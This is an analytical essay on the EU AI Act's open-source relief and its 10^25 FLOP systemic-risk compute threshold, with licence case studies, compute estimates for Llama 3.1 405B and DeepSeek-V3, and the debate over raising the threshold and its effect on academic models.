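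The clause covers more than hosting. Revenue from any source, including that of affiliated companies, counts towards the $20 million. A telecoms group with a small model-hosting subsidiary would therefore need Moonshot's agreement even to run K3 in its own customer-service chatbot, unless it used the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. Purely internal use is exempt. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

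K3 fails because its licence requires a separate commercial agreement for a specific kind of business. This requirement disqualifies K3 even though the clause doesn't mention a fee and other companies do host the model. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Willison also credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". Moonshot is therefore not openwashing K3, but it can't claim the relief either. Each release needs its own check, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became available in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

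### Safety terms

Plain restrictions are easy to spot, but those a developer justifies on safety grounds are harder to judge because the Commission allows some of them. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such a restriction must be proportionate to the risk and use objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

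This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation of the right to use, which accepts no restrictions beyond attribution and terms for redistribution. It also conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's long-held position that an open-source licence may not exclude any field of activity, however objectionable. The Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A licence that forbids helping to build weapons could therefore qualify for EU relief and still not be open source by the Initiative's standard.

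If Meta deleted the user threshold and the EU exclusion from the Llama 4 licence, whether the model qualified for relief would depend on the acceptable use policy. Among other things, the policy prohibits impersonation, fake reviews, spam, and passing off the model's output as human work. Impersonation can seriously harm someone's rights, but spam is mostly a nuisance, and presenting a Llama-written wedding speech as one's own endangers nobody. One lawyer could reasonably conclude that the policy is too broad, and another could reply that the Commission would not withdraw relief over a ban on spam.

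A developer might also present a commercial restriction as a safety measure. It could cite security to let only approved companies host its model, and then approve those that pay. The Commission anticipated something like this when it barred criteria that unfairly target particular users. But applying that rule requires examining the developer's reasons, which takes far longer than checking a licence for a user threshold.

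The Initiative's rule is much easier to apply, but some developers who worry about misuse might keep their weights private if they couldn't attach conditions. Since the relief only concerns paperwork, tolerating a few sincere safety terms does the public little harm, even if criminals will ignore them. It affects developers more, because they lose some of the certainty that a licence test should give them.

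### Secret training data and unchecked claims

The guidelines deal more thoroughly with missing rights than with missing information. The relief doesn't depend on publishing the dataset or training code, so a model with an Apache licence and undisclosed data can qualify, although Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would rate it poorly.

To meet the stricter Open Source AI Definition, a developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative does not require developers to release the data itself, because they often have no right to share it.

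Nobody checks a claim to the relief in advance. A developer that decides it qualifies doesn't prepare the documents, and it has no duty to tell the AI Office that it is relying on the exemption. If it has misread its own licence, the mistake may come to light only when officials ask for the missing documents. However, the licence is public, so a competitor or journalist can compare it with the Commission's list in an afternoon. Outsiders can't check a company's account of how it trained a model that easily.

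Yew and colleagues treat openwashing as a form of what they call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They include only conduct that would also make economic sense for a company, and they divide it into three tiers. In the first, a company may try to stay outside the Act altogether, for example by adding a human reviewer so that its product no longer looks autonomous. In the second, it may try to fit within one of the exemptions. In the third, it may accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. They compare the misuse of exemptions to Japan's whaling programme, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research.

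A review of the licence would miss some tactics that developers could use under the open-source exemption. A developer could leave out the safety filters that a business would need to use the model lawfully in the EU, or release a model that is too expensive for most companies to run. The weights of Kimi K3, for instance, take up 1.56 terabytes, and few small companies could run a model that size themselves. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026) raises the same concern about poorer countries, where people may have every legal right to a model but no computers to run it on.

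A model's large size alone is weak evidence of bad faith, since larger models are often better. But when few users can run a model themselves, most depend on companies that host it, so the right to host becomes the most valuable right in the licence. The Commission therefore has good reason to be strict about clauses like the one in K3.

The taxonomy lists ways companies could avoid the Act, but Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance so far. Their main remedy for misuse of the exemptions was technical standards specifying what a developer must release and how, but the Commission has yet to request any for general-purpose models.

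### What would a stricter definition achieve?

A stricter definition would reduce openwashing only if developers opened their models further to meet it. They could instead give up the relief and do the paperwork. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to examine this choice in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

Their model has two companies. A developer owns a general-purpose model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A specialist then fine-tunes it for a particular use, raising its performance to α₁. Revenue equals final performance. Greater openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper but reduces what the developer can charge for access. The regulator sets an openness threshold θ on the same scale, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a compliance cost p.

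If the model is closed, the developer receives a share δ of the revenue. Opening it up loses some of that revenue and adds the cost of preparing the release, which rises with α₀. In return the developer gains reputation, worth ε per unit of performance, and saves hosting costs of c per unit. Opening the model just far enough to meet the threshold therefore pays only if

p > θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

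Suppose a developer would keep half the revenue, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01, the threshold is 0.5, and fine-tuning adds very little. Opening a model with performance 1 is then worthwhile only if the compliance cost exceeds about 0.67. For a model with performance 5, the cost must exceed about 3.35. A better model earns its owner more when kept closed, so a fixed saving on compliance matters less. A higher threshold raises the required cost in the same proportion.

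The effect of regulation in this game depends on the model's strength, the openness threshold and the compliance cost. When the model is weak, a moderate threshold can benefit both companies, because the developer shares a model it would otherwise have closed and the specialist improves it substantially. When the model is stronger, openness helps the specialist at the developer's expense. If the threshold is high and the compliance cost is too low to make opening up worthwhile, the developer stays closed and pays the cost, and neither company gains. If the threshold and the cost are both very high, the developer may withdraw from the market. Developers that do meet the threshold open their models only as far as it requires.

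Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition between several developers, and that real negotiations may not follow their bargaining rules. They also reduce openness to one number, so a developer could in principle make up for a restrictive licence with better documentation, whereas under the Act the loss of a single right disqualifies a model from relief. Their game has no openwashing because they assume that the regulator always knows how open a model is, so developers can't claim more openness than they provide. Their analysis is best read as an account of what honest developers would do, and its numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

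The case for requiring data and code is that it would better serve transparency, one of the stated reasons for the relief, since it is hard to call a model transparent when nobody outside the company knows what went into it. Qiu and colleagues note that under Singapore's framework for generative AI, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch, including the data. Governments are also starting to agree on terms. *Open source in the AI age*, a discussion thread for a European conference on open-source law, reports that the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the Open Source Initiative.

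The objection is that few useful models would qualify. When the Initiative tested its definition in 2024, the models that passed included Pythia, from EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not pass. Pythia and OLMo are valuable to researchers, but neither was among the most capable models of its time. A strict standard might even leave no AI system that qualifies. When Stinckwich and colleagues published their report in 2026, no AI system had been certified under the digital public goods standard, which covers open technology that serves development goals, although work to adapt the standard to AI was still under way.

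Copyright makes it especially difficult to require developers to publish their full datasets. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes how even publicly funded European groups that want to build open models face copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty. A developer may be allowed to train on a lawfully obtained novel but not to put a copy of it online, so an EU rule requiring full publication would often require developers to break EU law. Some datasets also contain private or dangerous material that nobody should publish.

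Requiring training code and a detailed description of the data, as the Open Source AI Definition does, avoids most of that problem. Some developers would still lose a commercial advantage by disclosing these, and the relief offers them little in exchange. If Qiu and colleagues are roughly right about incentives, many would keep their methods secret and write the file for the AI Office instead. That would help officials, but the public would learn nothing new about the training.

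A stricter definition of open source would remove the relief from models with a permissive licence and undisclosed training methods, which European start-ups can already modify and sell without asking anyone. The developers usually accused of openwashing would be unaffected, because Llama 4 and Kimi K3 already fail on their licences. Some developers who lost the relief might then see less reason to keep their licences permissive. Any new requirement should therefore start with information that is easy to publish, and should exclude full datasets.

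## Is training compute a good place to draw the line?

An open licence brings relief only if a model stays out of the systemic-risk class, which for most developers depends on whether training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model belongs to the class, so its developer loses the paperwork relief and takes on safety duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of the risks behind those duties, including models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, autonomous models that escape human control, and large-scale disinformation. Training compute is a proxy for a model's ability, which is itself only a proxy for these dangers.

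### Why use a number like this?

A developer can work out the compute before training begins, for example from the hardware it plans to use. Suppose a laboratory books 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and expects to achieve 40% of that peak in practice. That comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the laboratory knows in advance that it will cross the threshold about a month into the run. It can't test the model's abilities that early, because the model doesn't exist yet.

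A compute threshold is also easy to apply. Lawyers may disagree about whether a ban on spam is a proportionate safety term in a licence, but not about whether 3 × 10^25 is more than 10^25. To get under the line, a developer has to train a smaller model, use less data or find a more efficient method, rather than reword a document.

Microsoft Deutschland wants a higher threshold, but it still prefers compute to the other quantities a regulator could easily count. Its paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asks for a tenfold increase but accepts compute for now as an imperfect stand-in for ability. It argues that the amount of training data reveals little without some measure of quality, and that the money invested is an even weaker indicator. Developers also have to track compute anyway to work out their energy use. The Bundestag lobby register's *EU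 Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026) attributes the paper to the company, which sent it to the German economy ministry in June 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has some evidence on how well training compute tracks ability. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch sometimes estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curves to estimate the unknown model's compute. To check the method, Epoch left out known models one at a time and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

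Training compute and model scores are fairly closely related, given that training runs differ by several powers of ten. A regulator could safely use this relationship to tell a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^26. It is much less reliable near the threshold, because two models with the same scores can easily differ in compute by a factor of two or more.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

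The second way to estimate compute needs no information about hardware. It is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which can be written as

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six comes from two stages. To process a token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as relating distant parts of a long text to each other, but it is usually close enough.

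Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI gives the same figure and rates it as one of its more precise estimates.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has more parameters in total, 671 billion. But it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its parameters are divided into many groups and a small component of the model selects a few groups for each token. It uses only 37 billion parameters at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

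6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters as N would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the Act presumed the model to pose systemic risk.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the chat versions of the two models. The table gives four of the results, in per cent.

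| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Above the compute threshold? | Yes | No |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 24.5 | 42.0 |

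The model with less than a tenth of the compute did as well on general knowledge and considerably better on the other three tests. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, and none of these tests measures whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Even so, it's hard to see why only the weaker model should have safety duties.

Which model the threshold misclassifies depends on the date. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, both V3 and Llama 3.1 were fairly close to the best available models, so the threshold should have covered V3 too. In December 2026 both are far behind, so it should no longer cover Llama 3.1. Unless Meta successfully contests the presumption, it has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1, a model from July 2024, into line with duties designed for the world's most advanced models.

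A developer whose model the threshold wrongly catches spends money on evaluations and documents that protect nobody, which could be a serious burden for open research groups. If the threshold wrongly misses a model, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to look for dangerous abilities or to track what happens after release. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that providers of models without systemic-risk status have no duty comparable to the monitoring and incident reporting required of providers of models with that status. The authorities might therefore learn of the mistake from press reports.

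Compute is a strange test for the paperwork relief. A product builder can't infer which company published better instructions from the fact that Meta used eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek. A compute limit on that relief makes sense only because supervisors want a full file on models they consider risky, so its usefulness again depends on whether the risky models are the ones above the threshold.

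### Why the same ability needs less compute

DeepSeek-V3 is an unusually clear case, but the same thing happens more gradually across the field as developers learn to prepare better data, design better architectures and waste fewer operations. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores alone, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the same model, which is above the threshold. It also overestimated the compute of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, by a factor of more than four.

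If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take little more than 10^24 FLOP in 2026, while the threshold would still be 10^25.

Distillation is a more direct shortcut, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers to a great many questions. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less training. Meyers and colleagues, whose paper Microsoft and Amazon supported through the think tank CERRE, expect distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a poor proxy for risk. They also question whether a model needs a large amount of compute to be risky.

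Regulators could count the compute the large model used to produce the answers. Microsoft objected to this in a paper while the Commission's guidelines were still in draft, arguing that a developer typically uses only some of the synthetic data it generates and cannot isolate the compute behind that portion. The bookkeeping objection is reasonable, but leaving the compute out would reward developers for moving work from the training run to data preparation. A developer that buys its answers from another company's model may also not know how much compute they took.

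Reinforcement learning adds ability after the main training run. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further in this way, and reported that R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 39% for V3. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the extra training counts towards it. But that training used little compute compared with the original run, so R1 remained well below 10^25 FLOP despite having abilities that V3 did not.

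A model can also give better answers by working longer on each one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 4 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 500 tokens and a hundred times as many for one of 50,000. Models trained to reason step by step can use the additional tokens to try several approaches and check their work. Generating longer answers doesn't change the training compute, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide how long it works.

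Epoch did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their scores also reflect the computation spent on answering. It counted them as above the threshold because they probably build on large base models and their developers have plenty of hardware. It thought smaller versions such as o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below it.

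Developers are getting more capability from each operation, and the largest training runs are also growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that these runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. A fixed threshold therefore misclassifies more models in both directions over time, as a growing number of capable models fall below it and more of the models above it are well behind the best.

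Changing the number can correct only one of these. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models with a given level of ability, and raise it to catch only the few most advanced models. The Act leans towards the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But someone who mainly worries about help with biological weapons has good reason to prefer the first, since a model doesn't become less useful to a terrorist when a better one comes out.

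### How many models are above 10^25?

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The newest are from mid-2025, so 33 is best read as a minimum. Epoch names another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. It doesn't count later variants of the same base model separately, and it doesn't check whether a model is on the EU market. One of the 33, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch compiled the list.

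Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models, and these cluster near the bottom of the range. Twelve are at or below 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), are above 10^26. When EU lawmakers negotiated the threshold in 2023, they evidently aimed to put it just below the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which is at 2.1 × 10^25.

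Much of the list is informed guesswork. Some entries rest on published details of the model and its data, others on benchmark scores or a chief executive's remark about the cost of training. Developers know their own figures much better than Epoch does, but if the AI Office relies on those figures, it has to take the developers' word for them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the EU's capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of compute.

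The number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold will keep growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help for a while, but Epoch forecast in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that can thoroughly examine only a handful of models each year would soon have the same difficulty at 10^26 as at 10^25.

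### Contesting the presumption

The Act treats the compute threshold as a presumption, so the threshold doesn't have to classify every model correctly. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out how a provider can contest the presumption and how the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A provider can argue in the notification due within two weeks that, because of its specific characteristics, its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

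According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The first argument would now fit Llama 3.1 405B very well. It would also fit the model of a university consortium that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to cover all the EU's languages and ends up two years behind the best commercial systems.

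Early notice is one of the main attractions of a compute threshold, but it also makes the presumption harder to rebut. A laboratory that plans its training carefully will know before training starts that it will cross the threshold, and the two-week notification period begins then. Article 52 provides for the laboratory to submit its arguments with the notification, when it can offer forecasts of the model's abilities but no test results.

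Waiting for an answer also carries a risk, because the duties apply from the time the model reaches the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. A cautious developer will therefore start complying straight away, and may have done much of the work it wanted to avoid by the time it wins. This is a nuisance for a large company, but a small open-source group might reasonably decide to stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

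Microsoft's paper describes a similar incentive. Under the draft guidelines, a company that modified a model just below the threshold could push the combined compute over it and become the provider of a systemic-risk model. The company might therefore avoid even a small change that would make the model safer. Any sharp line creates this kind of incentive, but it is particularly unfortunate when the line is meant to promote safety.

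### Reaching models below the line

The Commission can designate models that the compute threshold misses as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, they include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can access.

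Some of these criteria fit open-weight models badly. The developer of a hosted model can count its users, but someone who publishes weights can count only downloads, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a cloud company with a million customers. Whoever runs the model also decides what tools it can access. Under the annex, the Commission has enough discretion to work around these gaps and could have considered a model such as DeepSeek-V3 based on its abilities. But a developer would find it hard to predict the outcome from the criteria before release.

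A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons, and can ask again six months after each refusal. The Commission can designate a model above the threshold even if the provider failed to report it.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. The Commission's page on the article links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its FAQ describes the power to designate models but names none that it has designated. This doesn't prove that there have been no designations, but the developer of a capable open model below the threshold will find no precedent on either page for how capable a model must be to be designated.

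The remaining way to correct the threshold is to change it by delegated act. Article 51(3) (text at ai-act-law.eu) also lets the Commission use such acts to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capabilities, and Article 52 lets it update the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission could therefore keep a compute figure to decide who must notify, and give developers tests that would let them predict fairly well which models it will release from the class, rather than only choosing between 10^25 and 10^26.

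### Should the threshold rise to 10^26?

The dispute has focused on the size of the compute threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France called for a revision in a document dated 20 January 2025, before any of the duties applied. It wanted the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August that year. It also wanted to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, to the whole AI supply chain.

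Bertuzzi and Comte note that France's economy ministry was trying to promote domestic start-ups such as Mistral AI. Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, both a little above the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold would have excluded both models while still covering Grok-3 and probably Claude Opus 4.

Germany joined the campaign, and by July 2025 both governments were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use. Their support shows that people who take the risks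 very seriously can still think the figure is out of date.

The software industry association BSA (2025) warned that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify which companies the law covers. Microsoft asked for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025, arguing that the existing one covers models less capable than lawmakers intended. It also asked that developers be allowed to use a capability test instead, although it conceded that benchmarks quickly stop being useful and lack common standards.

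The Commission has been slow to revise the compute threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September, and it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The consolidated Act of July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25. Uuk's account of the 18 November meeting of member-state representatives on the AI Board mentions a review of technological developments, but no new threshold.

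The case for raising the threshold is fairly good if the class is supposed to contain only the most advanced models. A threshold set just below GPT-4's training compute now covers less advanced models too, and the time the AI Office spends on models from 2024 leaves it less time for new ones.

But a higher threshold would also release capable open models from the safety duties. The laboratory from the first section trained an open model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At a threshold of 10^26, it would get its paperwork relief back and would no longer have to evaluate the model for systemic risks or reduce them. Restoring the paperwork relief might be harmless, but the laboratory would be freed from the safety duties even if its methods were much better than those of 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 shows how much difference methods can make. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch's list, 23 would drop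 below the new threshold, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The Commission could still designate any of these models individually if the threshold were raised, but this is a weaker argument for raising it because the Commission does not appear to be preparing to do so. The internal note that prioritized the threshold review listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, though it was unclear whether that ruled out work on them in 2026. Raising the threshold before clarifying those criteria would remove a large group of models from the presumption without clear rules for bringing the dangerous ones back.

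The new figure wouldn't last either. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will grow tenfold in about 18 months, and the Commission would soon face the same request. It would do better to settle the designation criteria and give developers a workable way to rebut the presumption before changing the figure.

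## Does the compute threshold burden open science?

Universities, public laboratories and non-profit groups tend to publish far more about their models than companies do, and they have fewer lawyers. If the 10^25 FLOP threshold took away their paperwork relief and gave them safety duties they couldn't carry out, that would be a strong argument against it. In March 2024, Castro's *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* called the threshold arbitrary and warned that the Act's complexity might make it harder for decentralised projects with no company behind them to reach the EU.

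None of the public and non-profit models compared below has crossed the compute threshold, though one is close. For many more, either their compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, or it is unclear whether the Act covers them.

### How far below the threshold are public models?

Apertus, a family of models led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, comes closest to the threshold. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training compute of the first 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The other figures in the table use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. For two releases involving OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, the inputs come from its *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) and *Prelude 9B*. For Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute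 for AI, they come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer Apertus.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Growth needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM reference models (each) | 2.15 billion | 0.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^21 | about 7,800-fold |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 18-fold |
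| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.5-fold |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5-fold |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.3-fold |

Apertus is unusual. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls it the first achievement of its kind for academia at the 70-billion-parameter scale. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for all 24 official EU languages. That model would need about 76 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold, five times as many as the first Apertus used.

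The Apertus team made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, on about two trillion more tokens. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so it counts the compute from both versions together. Three more updates of that size would bring Apertus to about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A public team could therefore cross the threshold through repeated updates to one model, without any single run reaching it.

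One rule for counting compute favours open projects. A developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including any samples it discarded, but may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access. It may also leave out compute used for testing, so a careful safety evaluation can't push a model over the threshold.

### What a run of that size costs

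*Olmo 3* (2025) provides a convenient starting point. The team had 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days, and it prices them at $2 an hour:

1,024 × 56 × 24 ≈ 1.38 million chip-hours ≈ $2.75 million

That paid for about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A 10^25 FLOP run at the same efficiency would take 11.8 million chip-hours and cost about $23.5 million.

The Apertus team estimated that it could repeat its first 70-billion-parameter training run in 90 days on 4,096 chips, overheads included. At that rate, a run at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 134 days and 13 million chip-hours, or $26 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for V3, which used a third of the threshold compute, so a run at the threshold would cost about $17 million. A 10^25 run in 2026 therefore costs roughly $17 million to $26 million in chip time, if $2 per chip-hour is still a fair price.

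The whole project costs more than the final training run. Xu and colleagues logged about two million chip-hours in the main training runs for Apertus 1.5, but the project's allocation was nine million. Salaries and data preparation add to the cost.

Few academic groups have enough compute to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and this shortage limits the size of their models more than the AI Act does. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, named securing more compute as a significant remaining challenge. The consortium plans a larger model than Prelude, but even a model trained with ten times Prelude's compute would be well below the threshold.

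### The duties that start at 10^23

Most of the models in the table fall between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Even with the open-source relief, their developers must have a copyright policy and a training summary. These requirements can apply to quite small models too. *UberWeb* (2026) puts SmolLM3, which has only three billion parameters, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody appears to have published a measured compliance cost for an open general-purpose model. The €400,000 estimate mentioned earlier covers duties that open developers mostly don't have. There is evidence, however, that public teams can produce the documents. The Apertus team publishes a training summary on the Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright, but doesn't say how long they took to write. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Prelude's model card also comes with the required summary.

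Both teams had good reason to keep track of their data anyway, because they wanted other researchers to be able to inspect it. A group that hadn't recorded where its web pages came from would have a much harder time. Respecting copyright can also reduce the amount of training data. The Apertus team removed material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including material crawled before the opt-out.

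Fixed documentation costs burden small projects most. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model that cost about €500,000 to train. If the paperwork took €50,000 of staff time, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add 10% to that cost but only about 0.2% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Any harm that documentation does to open science therefore probably falls on projects well below the systemic-risk threshold.

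### Does publishing a model end the research exclusion?

EngGPT2 also shows how uncertain the Act's scope is. Its developers calculated its training compute at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models, but classed it as one anyway. They may be right if the model is unusually versatile, but they could also be taking on duties the Act doesn't impose on them.

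For universities, the research exclusion is the harder problem. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. A laboratory that trains a model and studies it in-house is therefore fairly safe.

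Wernick and Meding (2026) first argued in June 2025, in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, that publication can end this protection. Their reasoning is that Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and that uploading a model to a public repository can amount to placing it on the market. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to upload their models with their papers, so Wernick and Meding conclude that a researcher who follows normal scientific practice may become a provider with legal duties.

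The best reply is that the Act only covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university posting a model beside a paper isn't obviously doing business. Under the EU's general guidance on product law, the answer depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Wernick and Meding argue that "commercial" must have a broad meaning because the Act counts public authorities among possible providers. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a public body can also engage in commercial activity, for example by selling access to a model. But a university that regularly releases new versions and works with companies would be unwise to rely on being outside the Act.

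The Commission's guidelines contain a hint of support for the researchers. After a public consultation, the Commission raised its indicative figure to 10^23 FLOP. It explained in a footnote that several of the smaller models it had examined came from non-commercial groups and were used only for research, so they did not represent what the Act should cover. It did not say what happens when such a group trains a larger model, as the Apertus team did.

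A university could label its model "for research only", which might support the argument that the model falls outside the Act. If that argument failed, the university would have no open-source relief and would have to provide the full technical documentation. A permissive licence is safer for a group that expects the Act to apply, even though it weakens the claim that the model serves only science.

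Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first. They worry more that university lawyers will advise against publishing. In their judgement, which rests on an analogy with the EU's data protection law, the chance that the Act will influence research is above 50%. The Commission could easily remedy the problem by stating when academic publication counts as placing a model on the market.

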